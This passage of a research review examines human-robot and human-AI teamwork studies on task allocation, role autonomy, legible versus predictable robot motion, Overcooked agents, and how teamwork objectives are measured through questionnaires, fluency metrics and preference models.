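But handing over the decisions can leave people less aware of their team's work, and they may not notice. In another experiment for the 2017 paper, 20 people worked under one of the three arrangements from the earlier study. After about 200 seconds, the experimenters stopped the work and asked what each team member was doing and had already done. They counted each job wrongly named or left out as an error. People made 2.13 errors about the team's current work when the robot had assigned the jobs, and 0.67 when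 they had picked their own. For completed work, they made 7.88 errors when the robot had assigned the jobs and 3.38 when they had assigned every job themselves. In every case, they had been given three minutes to study the schedule.

Choosing their own jobs may be enough for people to keep track of what is happening now, though the groups were small and the benefit for tracking past work was not significant. Keeping track matters most if the robot breaks down and the person has to take over.

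The participants in these experiments came mostly from around a university, and none of them depended on the work for a living. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of workplace research, describes a study of factories that use AI, where the strongest predictor of workers' wellbeing was how much influence they felt they had over the AI's decisions. This doesn't establish that influence improves wellbeing, since contented workers may also feel more influential. But it is a good reason not to assume that factory workers would give up control as readily as students did.

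### Choosing while working

People seem to want control more when they can use it as they work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people worked with a robot on figures such as a man and a tree. In one arrangement, the system assigned seven activities to the person and seven to the robot. In the other, people chose what to do next and could tell the robot what to do, such as finish the left figure while they did the right one. All but two participants preferred the second arrangement. They said they felt more in control, found the robot easier to predict, were more active and enjoyed the work more.

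Saying a sentence takes far less effort than writing a schedule, which may explain why these participants wanted control and Gombolay's didn't. As in the Lego experiment, people who could choose also did more work, averaging 8.7 activities instead of 7. No two of them divided the work the same way, so no fixed division would have suited everyone. However, they both chose their own tasks and directed the robot, so their preference doesn't show which of the two they valued.

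The target game isolates the choice of one's own task much better, because the Omit agent took no instructions and left people the targets they had chosen. Mayer and colleagues see Omit's popularity as support for agents that defer to people, and suggest giving people more autonomy by letting them delegate tasks or by keeping the players in separate areas. People working with Omit can choose their own tasks without managing the agent, though they may value the lack of interference more than the freedom to choose.

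### Leading and following

In some tasks, one partner has to lead at every moment. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) split a physical job into controlling a tool's position and controlling its force, and gave each part to either the person or the robot. People rated each arrangement for usefulness and satisfaction from −2 to 2. They gave the highest ratings, 1.04 for usefulness and 0.94 for satisfaction, when they controlled the position and the robot controlled the force. They gave the lowest, −0.01 and −0.62, when these roles were reversed.

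People rated the work almost equally demanding when they both steered the tool and supplied the force (66.5 out of 100) and when they supplied only the force (65.5), but they were significantly more satisfied doing both. Physical effort therefore doesn't explain why they disliked following. Apparently they minded pushing the tool much more when the robot decided where it went.

However, people seem to have been fairly happy either to steer or to let the robot do everything. When the robot did everything, their ratings of 0.66 and 0.52 were not significantly lower than when they steered, and they rated the robot itself as most useful and engaging. The unpopular role was doing the physical work under the robot's direction, which is roughly the role a factory worker has if a robot plans the work but does little of the fetching. The Lego builders accepted that role, perhaps because they could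 still build in their own way after the robot told them which kit to build.

Preferences about roles may also be partly habit. *Givers & Receivers perceive handover tasks differently* (2017) studied people who passed objects to one another. When asked which role they would take in a future experiment, 66% of the givers and 90% of the receivers wanted to keep the one they had. Giving was the harder job, which may explain why more givers wanted to switch, but most still preferred to keep it. If an engineer asks people about their favourite role after a session, their answers could therefore reflect the role they have got used to.

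How much people want a robot to lead may also change with experience. Many participants in *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) wanted robots to start with little autonomy and gain more as they adapted to the user's habits. Others wanted to work out the tasks in conversation with the robots, though some worried that this would be inefficient. A single session can't capture how these preferences change, because people haven't had time to build confidence in the robot.

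### Rewriting the partner

Setting two controls is a limited way to direct an agent. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people rewrite the agent's decision rules. They trained an Overcooked agent whose policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that ends in an action such as fetching an onion. Between rounds, people could add or remove questions and change the actions or their probabilities, with no time limit. The tree could have up to 16 endings.

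Fifty people, ten per condition, each played four rounds in two kitchens. The first group edited the agent's tree. The second watched the agent retrain itself for five minutes after each round and then saw its new tree. The third saw a tree that never changed, and the fourth played with the same unchanging agent without seeing its tree. The fifth played with a neural network trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, which nobody could inspect or edit.

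In a kitchen where the cooks could work separately but earned more by combining ingredients, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than people who played with the unedited one, and they improved over the four rounds. Seeing the tree without being able to change it had no such benefit. In a kitchen where the cooks had to rely on each other, no group improved significantly, and the neural network outscored all four kinds of tree agent.

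The tree agents started at a disadvantage. In the kitchen where editing helped, the tree averaged 171 points with its training partner, while the network averaged 295. The trees were also very simple before people edited them, with only two or three endings after the researchers removed redundant branches. People who edited the trees closed enough of the gap that their scores in this kitchen were no longer significantly below those of people who played with the network, but with ten people per group, this is weak evidence that the two groups did equally well.

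The ratings followed a similar pattern. In the kitchen where editing helped, people viewed the agent they edited more positively, and judged the teamwork with it more fluent, than the agent that retrained itself or the one whose tree they couldn't see. They did not rate it significantly differently from the neural network. Paleja and colleagues note that people generally rated higher-scoring agents better, so the benefits of editing may have come largely from better play.

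The researchers report no significant difference in ratings between people who edited the tree and people who only saw it, which is the comparison that would best isolate the effect of control. McDonald and Gonzalez did find such a difference between settings that people chose and settings that they only saw, but they had many more participants and a much simpler form of control. Editing a decision tree is closer to programming. People who were familiar with decision trees improved more, and usability scores for the editing screen varied widely, with some above 75 and others below 35. People who gave it low scores may have found directing their partner an extra chore.

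## Does predictability matter apart from its effect on the score?

When McDonald and Gonzalez showed people an agent's settings without letting them change anything, people rated the agent as more predictable but not significantly more enjoyable. If people liked predictability for its own sake, they would probably have enjoyed the agent more, so they may want predictability mainly because it helps them plan.

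### Expected movements and clear goals

A person who knows what a robot is trying to do can predict how it will move. A person who doesn't know has to work out the goal from the movements so far. Foreseeing a partner's next move, which is what predictability usually means, can take both kinds of inference. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that a movement can make one of them easier and the other harder. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define the two properties like this:

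- **Predictable motion** matches what an observer would expect, given the goal.
- **Legible motion** lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

They compare this with handwriting. People try to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

Both formulas assume that observers expect a robot to be efficient. Let ξ be the robot's path and C[ξ] its cost, such as its length. Then

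predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

which lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the cheapest path. For legibility, suppose that the robot started at S and has now reached Q. The observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable if the path so far is an efficient way to start towards it. The legibility of the whole path is then

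legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(real goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal, weighted by f(t). The weight is larger early in the movement, when knowing the goal is most useful.

### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. Let the cost of a path be its length in units of 10 cm. Both cups are equally far from the start, so if they also seemed equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the right-hand cup simplify to exp(d_left − d_right), where each d is the distance from the hand to that cup. The table compares a straight path with one that first swings out to a point 20 cm to the right.

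| | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 41 cm | 51 cm |
| Predictability | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Distance to the right-hand cup, once the hand is 20 cm forward | 21 cm | 22 cm |
| Distance to the left-hand cup at that point | 25 cm | 36 cm |
| Observer's probability for the right-hand cup | 61% | 80% |

An observer who already knew the goal would expect the straight path. But an observer who didn't know it would still be unsure when the hand was halfway there, because the straight path is also a fairly good way to start towards the left-hand cup. The wider path is less expected and gives the goal away sooner. (The exact percentages depend on the unit of cost. A smaller unit would represent an observer who expects stricter efficiency, and would raise both of them.)

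Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test these ideas with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Viewers said the efficient path matched their expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points out of 7, and they identified the goal better from the legible path. Both effects were small, and viewers did not find HERB's efficient path closer to what they expected. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One person thought it would swing wide because its big hand might knock over the other object, while another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Predictability therefore depends on the observer as well as the robot, so an engineer can't guarantee it just by making the robot efficient.

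A path can also be too exaggerated. In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa varied how far the robot could depart from the efficient path by capping the cost function C[ξ] at β. Legibility improved until β reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, people who watched the first half of the movement were less confident about the goal at β = 320 than at β = 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

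### Making tea with a robot

People who only watch a video have no actions of their own to plan. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the person collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, so the person needed to know which cup the robot was reaching for.

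Each person worked with a robot that used three kinds of motion, all taking the same time. Predictable motion took the efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated that path to reveal the goal. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, so it could take a very odd route. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so the robot sometimes seemed to be reaching for the wrong cup. This makes functional motion look worse than it would be on average.

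The main test was an order where the cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and they were slowest with functional motion. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible version, even though the practice round had used predictable motion, which should have made predictable motion seem normal. Functional motion scored lowest on every rating scale, while legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly.

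These preferences suggest that people cared more about knowing what to do next than about seeing the movement they expected. They don't show that people would still prefer legible motion if it made no difference to performance, because 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the two were equally fast. The average time for the whole order did not differ significantly (p = 0.27), partly because some people guessed the cup early but looked back to check.

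People also tended to rate the legible motion as more *predictable*, and their ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91. Dragan and colleagues think people found one motion easier to work with and then decided they would have expected it. They tested this with 16 people who only watched videos instead of fetching ingredients. These people chose the efficient path as the more expected one about 70% of the time. The published p-value of 0.0251 is exactly what 22 out of 32 choices would give, so each person probably chose twice, and the test seems to treat those choices as independent. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests, but it fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, people who call a partner predictable may partly mean that it was easy to work with.

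There is slight evidence that erratic movement bothers people even when they already know the robot's goal. For two of the four orders, participants knew in advance which cup the robot would take. One said that functional motion still made her less confident on those orders, and some leaned away from the arm. Others carried on working as normal, and one liked the functional version best.

When a partner becomes predictable may also matter. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) compared a robot following an optimal plan with two robots whose remaining steps were meant to be easy to predict, one after its first target and the other after its second. People who had seen two targets preferred both of these robots to the optimal one. People who had seen only one strongly preferred the robot designed to be predictable by then to the one that became predictable later. No plan is more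 efficient than an optimal one, so people weren't choosing the most efficient robot. But they had to predict the rest of the plan, so a predictable robot made their task easier.

### Displaying the agent's next moves

Making a robot more predictable normally means changing what it does, which can also make it faster, slower or more awkward to work beside. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people more information about an Overcooked agent without changing the agent itself. They trained a separate program to predict the agent's next three moves from the last ten steps of the game, and showed these predictions as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor while people played.

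Eighty-seven people took part, in three groups. One group saw the program's predictions, another saw random predictions, and the third saw none. Everyone played 80-second games in five kitchens with two agents, one trained by self-play and the other by Strouse and colleagues' method. In these games, between 60% and 87% of the program's predictions were correct, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

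The real predictions significantly improved scores in four of the five kitchens, compared with no predictions. Random predictions brought no such improvement, so the arrows alone can't explain the higher scores. In the fifth kitchen, one player could easily fill the pots while the other served, so their routes hardly crossed. Better information about the agent apparently helped only where people needed to plan around it.

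The ratings come from the four kitchens where scores improved. People who saw real predictions felt better able to predict the agent's intentions than people who saw random predictions or none, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the agent. They rated the cooperation as more efficient than the random-prediction group did, but not clearly more efficient than the group without predictions did.

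The result for satisfaction is weak evidence that people don't value predictability for its own sake. The team's score also rose without making people significantly more satisfied, so the same reasoning would imply that they don't care about the score, which is hard to believe. People may have credited the display with the improvement, since they rated it separately and liked the real predictions better than the random ones. Each person also saw only one type of display, so they had nothing to compare it with. Wang and colleagues suggest that this led people to give ratings nearer the middle of the scale, which hid some of the benefit.

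### An agent that circled one way

The agents in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) differed in how they moved. The paper introduced COLE, one of the agents that Biswas and colleagues later found ignoring people's onions. Each participant played in the five standard kitchens with COLE and with one of four other agents. After every game, they rated the teamwork, the agent's contribution and how well they understood its intentions. The analysis used 130 valid questionnaires.

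People rated COLE higher than all four other agents in three kitchens. In Coordination Ring, a small kitchen that the cooks walk around in a loop, they rated an agent called MEP slightly higher than COLE. Recordings showed that MEP always went anticlockwise, while COLE changed its route to suit the situation and got into more conflicts. Li and colleagues think that MEP's regular route made it easy to adapt to, and that this misled people into overestimating its contribution and the quality of the teamwork.

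MEP's regular route may not have misled people. Its teams also scored slightly higher than COLE's in that kitchen, so people could have been right that MEP contributed more, and they were presumably right that they understood where it was going. To show that regularity distorted people's judgements, Li and colleagues would need an agent that took a regular route without scoring any better.

People who played with both agents in all five kitchens preferred COLE overall, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means the strongest preference for COLE. They averaged 0.61 on the same scale for which agent they understood better, so COLE's changing routes didn't make it harder to understand overall. But COLE also scored higher in the three kitchens where it had the better ratings, and participants could earn a bonus for reaching a target score, so they could also have preferred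 COLE because it helped them score more.

### Holding everything else constant

Most of this evidence is consistent with people wanting predictability because it makes planning easier. People preferred a less expected movement when it let them work out sooner what to do, and information about the agent's next moves improved scores only where the players could get in each other's way. People may also like predictability for its own sake, but none of these studies separates that preference from the practical benefits.

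The effect of predictability is usually hard to separate from the effect of the score because predictability improves performance. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) found that agents' predictability had positive effects on both trust and task performance in an aiming game. People could have trusted the predictable agents simply because they did better with them. Based on McDonald and Gonzalez's figures, if a predictable partner helped a person serve half a dish more per round, we would expect the person's enjoyment to rise by about 0.6 steps on their 21-step scale, even if the person didn't care about predictability itself.

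Adjusting for the score afterwards, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, only partly solves the problem. If unpredictable partners lower the score, someone who reaches five dishes with an unpredictable partner has probably played better, or been luckier, than someone who reaches five with a predictable one. People with the same score may therefore still differ in ways that affect how much they enjoyed the game.

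A better experiment would give the person no practical use for the prediction. The person and the agent could work in separate kitchens, with their soups counting towards one total. The agent would serve a soup every 25 seconds in both versions, but in one it would always take onions from the same crate, and in the other it would pick at random between two equally distant crates. The person could watch the agent, but its choice of crate wouldn't affect their own work. The score, the agent's speed, the division of work and the amount of interference would be the same in both versions. If people still preferred the regular agent, that would suggest they like regularity itself.

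If people showed no preference between a regular and an irregular partner, the reason might be that they only care about regularity when they share a space with the partner. Researchers could add a test in a shared kitchen, with a display that always shows each agent's next move correctly. The two agents would also have to block the person's way equally often. The irregular agent would then be as easy to plan around as the regular one, so any remaining preference for the regular agent would need another explanation. Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to this test because it changed the information people received while keeping the agents the same, but the scores changed too.

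### Predictable partners that don't help

A predictable agent isn't necessarily useful, since it could simply stand in a corner all game. An agent with a fixed routine can also leave the person to do all the adapting. MEP's route worked well with people who could plan around it, but Li and colleagues report that it did worse with less intelligent partners, including a program trained to imitate human play.

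An agent can use many kinds of move and still be predictable, as long as each one makes sense in its situation. In Hanabi, people gave somewhat higher ratings to agents that used a wider variety of moves. People need to foresee how the agent will respond, including to their own actions. The Omit agent in the target game kept adjusting to the person, but it did so by a simple rule that people could learn.

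Wang and colleagues' study offers some evidence that adapting to people needn't make an agent less predictable. In one case, the agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method took a route that avoided the person, while the self-play agent moved straight toward them. The prediction program was also more accurate for the more cooperative agent in all five kitchens, averaging about 80% when people were playing, compared with about 70% for the other agent. But the program was trained on thousands of steps of an agent's play, so its accuracy may not reflect how easily a person could predict the same agent.

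## How can these objectives be measured?

Researchers can ask people about a partner, have them choose between partners, or record what happens while they play. None of these methods is enough alone. For example, a log of who carried each onion shows how the team divided the work, but not whether anybody minded. The table gives a possible question and a possible record for each objective.

| Objective | Question | Record | What the record misses |
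|---|---|---|---|
| Workload fairness | Did you and your partner share the work fairly? | Jobs, distance or time for each player | Which standard of fairness the person applies |
| Role autonomy | Could you choose which jobs to do? | How often the person changes jobs | Whether they changed because they wanted to |
| Predictability | Could you tell what your partner would do next? | The person's guesses about the next move when the game pauses | Whether they care |
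| Contribution | Would the team have done worse without you? | The team's score minus its score when the person does nothing | Whether they feel useful |

### Single questions

A single question takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it after every round, and many Overcooked studies rely on just a few. But a person's mood or the exact wording can easily change one answer. Averaging several answers about the same thing reduces this noise. If any two questions correlate at r, the average of k questions has a reliability of

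k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. At r = 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.5 and four have a reliability of 0.8.

Some questionnaire items ask several things at once. *CollabBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that play cooperative games, includes a study in which 15 people rated their AI partner on five items. One item combines whether the partner's actions fitted the shared goals, whether it seemed to understand the plan, and whether its actions made sense. Someone whose partner understood the plan but carried it out badly has no good way to answer. The study also measured empathy with one item, so it couldn't reduce noise by averaging answers to several.

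### Two scales for cooperation

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig and colleagues developed two longer questionnaires. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative a partner seemed during one task. It draws on joint activity theory, which holds that teammates need shared knowledge and the ability to predict and redirect each other. The theory lists eight characteristics of a good partner, such as making its intentions visible, knowing its own limits and responding to guidance. Attig and colleagues turned these into 15 statements. They later dropped one, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, because the answers to it didn't fit well with the answers to the others.

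The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt part of a team. It starts from evolutionary theory, in which cooperating means bearing a cost that benefits somebody else. On this view, a person can't feel part of a team just because the partner works hard. They must also feel that they are putting something in themselves. The scale therefore has three parts, with three statements each:

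- **Team** covers the two players together, for example whether they supported each other.
- **Self** covers what the person put in, for example whether they contributed to the common goal.
- **Partner** covers what the partner put in.

The researchers tested the scales in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, two games each with a human partner, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. In the second, 182 people checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, one of which didn't do what the user wanted. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner. They completed only the cooperativity scale, because the researchers didn't think a route planner had enough agency to be a teammate.

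These are the average ratings from the Hanabi study. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, averaged over all the conditions where the researchers used the scale.

| | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Teaming Perception, whole scale | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| Team part | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
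| Self part | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.55 |
| Partner part | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.77 |

The researchers predicted that people would rate the human highest and the learned agent lowest, and the ratings on both scales followed that order. The human's lead over the rule-based agent was small on the cooperativity scale (p = 0.021) and not significant on the teaming scale. Participants learned whether each partner was a human or a machine before they rated it, so their opinions of machines could have affected the ratings.

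The learned agent was likely to get low ratings because it had trained with only the rule-based agent and so would probably play badly with anyone else. The study shows that the scales can detect a bad partner, but it isn't evidence that people dislike learned agents in general.

The alpha of 0.93 is high partly because of the number of statements. By the formula above, 14 statements reach 0.93 if any two of them correlate at about 0.49. High reliability also doesn't establish what a scale measures. Cooperativity ratings correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the partner's competence, so people may largely have been rating how good the partner seemed. Attig and colleagues say that researchers still need to link the scales to task performance and other objective measures.

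### What the scales can show about the four objectives

Neither scale has a statement about whether the team divided the work fairly. The cooperativity scale includes a statement about whether the person could foresee the partner's reactions, on which the human and the rule-based agent both averaged 3.7 and the learned agent averaged 2.3. But because the scale has 14 statements, changing this answer from 1 to 6 would raise a person's overall score by only 0.36. A researcher interested in predictability should therefore look at that answer separately.

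The scale also has a statement about whether the person could influence how the partner proceeded, which is closer to directing the partner than to choosing one's own role. For example, a person working with the Omit agent in the target game could pursue any target they liked, but might still disagree that they had influenced the agent.

Contribution is even harder to measure. With all three Hanabi partners, people agreed about equally strongly that they had contributed to the common goal. Their ratings averaged 4.8 with the human, 5.0 with the rule-based agent and 4.8 with the learned agent. Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to describe themselves as cooperative whatever happens. They also note that Hanabi forces both players to cooperate, so people's actual contributions differed little. The Self part was more reliable in the chatbot study, where people could choose how much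 effort to make.

Among people rating the learned agent, those who thought it less competent tended to rate themselves higher on the Self part (a correlation of −0.36). They may have been flattering themselves, or they may really have contributed more to make up for a weak partner. Comparing the ratings with an objective measure of each person's contribution would help to settle this.

Including the Self part can also make a difference between partners look smaller. The learned agent was 1.9 points behind the human on the Team part but only 1.2 points behind on the whole scale, because the Self part's three statements about the person hardly changed. The researchers recommend reporting the three parts separately.

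### Idle time and other traces

Behaviour gives researchers a measure that doesn't depend on how people describe themselves. Studies of robots often measure fluency, meaning how smoothly teammates' actions fit together. Hoffman (2019) set out four measures of it:

- human idle time, the share of the task that the person spends waiting;
- robot idle time, the same for the robot;
- concurrent activity, the share of the task in which both are working;
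- functional delay, the time between one teammate finishing an action and the other starting the next.

Suppose that in a 100-second round the person works for 70 seconds, the robot works for 60, and they work at the same time for 40. Human idle time is then 30%, robot idle time is 40%, and concurrent activity is 40%.

Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns, and tested whether these measures correlated with how fluent the viewers judged the work to be. Human idle time and functional delay correlated significantly with those judgements, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not. So viewers seem to have minded the person's waiting more than the robot's. People who work with a robot themselves may react similarly. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 participants sorted materials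 with a robot and found the work more fluent and engaging when they and the robot worked at the same time than when they took turns. The researchers attribute this mainly to less human idle time.

Hoffman also has a questionnaire for fluency. According to the expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), he reported its reliability and a test of its validity, but not a test of its factor structure, which would help show whether the statements measure one thing or several.

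Idle time gives some indication of workload, but it is a poor measure of contribution. A person who spends the whole round fetching onions that nobody uses is never idle but contributes nothing. Collisions are a similarly ambiguous measure of predictability. They can happen because a partner is unpredictable, but an agent that always blocks the same doorway also causes them, even though its behavior is easy to predict.

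People can choose the same job for different reasons, so a record of their choices is not a direct measure of role autonomy. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club played with an AI teammate. On each turn, one teammate named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other decided which move to make with it. The person chose which role to take. Across 1,167 moves, people named the piece 558 times and chose the move 609 times, and they switched roles on 405 turns.

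In interviews, several players said they let the AI name the piece because doing so narrowed their options. One did so to test whether the AI would notice a piece under attack. Others named the piece themselves to stop the AI from making a serious mistake. The same record of choices could therefore come from someone who wanted control, was short of time or was testing their partner. Researchers need to ask people why they chose a role, or vary one possible reason and see whether the choices change.

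### Forced choice and the Bradley-Terry model

In a forced choice, a person who has played with two partners must say which they prefer. This avoids the problem that some people rate everything a 5 and others rarely go above 3. But a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is or what it is based on, and the person may have disliked both partners.

The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into one scale. It gives each partner a utility u and assumes that

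P(A chosen over B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B))

The choice depends only on the difference between the two partners' utilities. If the difference is 0, each partner has a 50% chance of being chosen. If partner A's utility is higher by 1.1, people choose A 75% of the time.

The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). The odds of A over C should then be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, which means people should choose A about 82% of the time. If they choose A less often than that, one number per partner isn't enough to describe their preferences.

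To find out *why* people choose a partner, researchers can build its utility from measurements, as Mayer and colleagues did for the target game. Take the two Overcooked conventions again, A with 10 soups and a gap of 8 between the players' contributions, and B with 9 soups and a gap of 1. Suppose the choices of many people suggest that each soup adds 0.4 to a partner's utility and each unit of the gap subtracts 0.1:

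u_A = 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.2

u_B = 0.4 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5

The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that 57% of people will choose B. The ratio of the weights is 0.1 / 0.4, so closing the gap by one unit is worth a quarter of a soup.

Those weights are averages, so they may not describe any individual player. If half the players always want the fair partner and half always want the high-scoring one, a model with one utility per partner will make everybody look indifferent. Researchers can avoid this by having each person make several choices and estimating separate weights for different people. The weights also depend on what researchers measure. If unfair partners also tend to block the person's way and the model leaves out blocking, the weight on unfairness will include the annoyance of being blocked.

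### Choosing whether to keep a partner

People may say they prefer a partner because they think the experimenter wants to hear it. To address this, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had participants play one round with an agent and then choose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. The choice could affect how much money they earned.

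The game was Coins, in which two players of different colours walk around a small room picking up coloured coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If each player takes one coin of their own colour, both gain 1 point, but if each takes one of the other's colour, both lose 1 point overall. Taking any available coin benefits a player whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both play this selfishly. This makes Coins a social dilemma rather than a common-payoff game like Overcooked or Hanabi.

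McKee and colleagues trained a selfish agent and a prosocial one that valued both players' rewards. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves. After each round, people rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for warmth and one for competence. People found the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and the original agents more competent than the clumsy versions.

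The table shows how well different information predicted people's preferences, measured by R², roughly the share of the variation a model explains. The third row isn't comparable with the others because the studies used different versions of R².

| Study | Participants | Preference measure | Person's own score | Which agents they met | Warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Stated preference between two agents | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
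| 2 | 99 | The same, with payoffs raised so nobody lost points | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 301 | Same agent again or play alone | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

In all three studies, people's impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than their scores did. Adding impressions to a model that already included the score also improved its predictions. People still tended to prefer agents with which they had earned higher scores.

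Warmth accounted for almost all the predictive power of people's impressions. In the third study, each extra unit of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would keep the agent. Competence made no significant difference there, and in the first two studies people liked an agent less if it seemed more competent, which McKee and colleagues didn't expect. One likely reason is that a competent selfish player is better at taking the other player's coins, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. In a common-payoff game like Overcooked, a competent partner also earns points for the person, so these results don't justify making the agent clumsy.

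Unlike a forced choice between two partners, letting people refuse a partner can show that they would rather have neither. But their decision also depends on what playing alone is like. Some people may expect to collect more coins without a rival, or may just want to be left in peace. The decision also doesn't show which of the partner's qualities mattered to them.

### Why ratings predict choices so well

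In the target game, people's ratings predicted 81–84% of their choices, while measures of what happened in the game predicted 62%. But the ratings may not have captured the causes of those choices any better. If a person likes an agent because it is blue, they might rate it as warm, fair and predictable, then choose it. Their ratings would predict the choice even though those qualities didn't cause it.

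A person's ratings and choice both depend on the same overall impression, mood and few minutes of play. The person may also want to be consistent, having just called the agent a good teammate. A model based on behaviour has none of these advantages. It can use only what the researchers recorded, and it has to estimate how much each collision or stolen target mattered to that person.

This problem also affects the results from Coins. The model that used only the agents' identities already captured every average difference between agents, including how warm people generally found them. In the second study, adding people's own impressions raised R² from 0.40 to 0.50. That improvement must come from people who judged the same agent differently. The agent may have treated them differently, but they may have called it warm because they already preferred it.

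Researchers could test this by having observers rate recordings of the games, then using those ratings to predict the players' choices. The ratings would miss anything only the players could notice, but an observer's rating can't just be the player's choice in another form. An easier improvement is to have half the participants choose before they rate, to see whether answering the rating questions first changes the choice.

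Counting the targets an agent has stolen may be more useful to an engineer than asking the person for a rating, even though the count is less accurate. The agent can keep count while it plays, whereas the person must stop and answer a question before it has a rating.

### Winning, order and short games

People may also rate a partner highly because the team won. The AI teammate in Nargund and colleagues' chess study played at the same strength for everyone. These are the average ratings after the game, out of 6.

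| | Won | Lost or drew | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 2.82 | 1.94 | 0.025 |
| Alignment with the AI's moves | 3.29 | 2.53 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 3.36 | 2.44 | 0.117 |

Winners were also 0.97 points more satisfied, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.22). All four differences are close to a full point, but only 21 people took part, 13 of whom won. With a correction for testing four ratings, even the difference in cohesion would not have been significant.

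People with a more helpful teammate may also have both won more often and rated it higher. Participants' chess ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and each faced an opponent of about their own strength, but the AI teammate was always set to 1500. It was therefore far stronger than a beginner's opponent but a liability to the best players. To isolate the effect of winning, researchers would need to vary the result without changing how the teammate plays, for example by randomly assigning an easier or harder opponent.

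The order in which people play with their partners also matters. If practice adds one soup to a team's score and everyone plays with agent A first, agent B will look one soup better than it is. Experimenters usually have half the participants start with each agent, so that both agents benefit equally from practice. This doesn't remove contrast effects, in which a mediocre agent seems excellent after a terrible one. Using only people's ratings of their first partner avoids both problems but discards much of the data. In the Hanabi validation study, the experimenters only partly balanced the order, because the human partner always came before or after both agents.

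Short games limit what any of these instruments can measure. In Coins, people's ratings of an agent after three separate one-minute rounds were fairly consistent (0.68 for warmth and 0.57 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement). People evidently form an impression quickly, but these ratings don't show that the impression would last a week. The problem is greater for the Teaming Perception Scale, which is meant to measure a feeling that grows over repeated cooperation. The Hanabi players completed it after only two games with each partner.

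### Language models as judges

Questionnaires are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model read a record of the game and rate the partner. *CollabBench* does this for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. Its judge divides a long game into short segments and deducts points for faults in each one.

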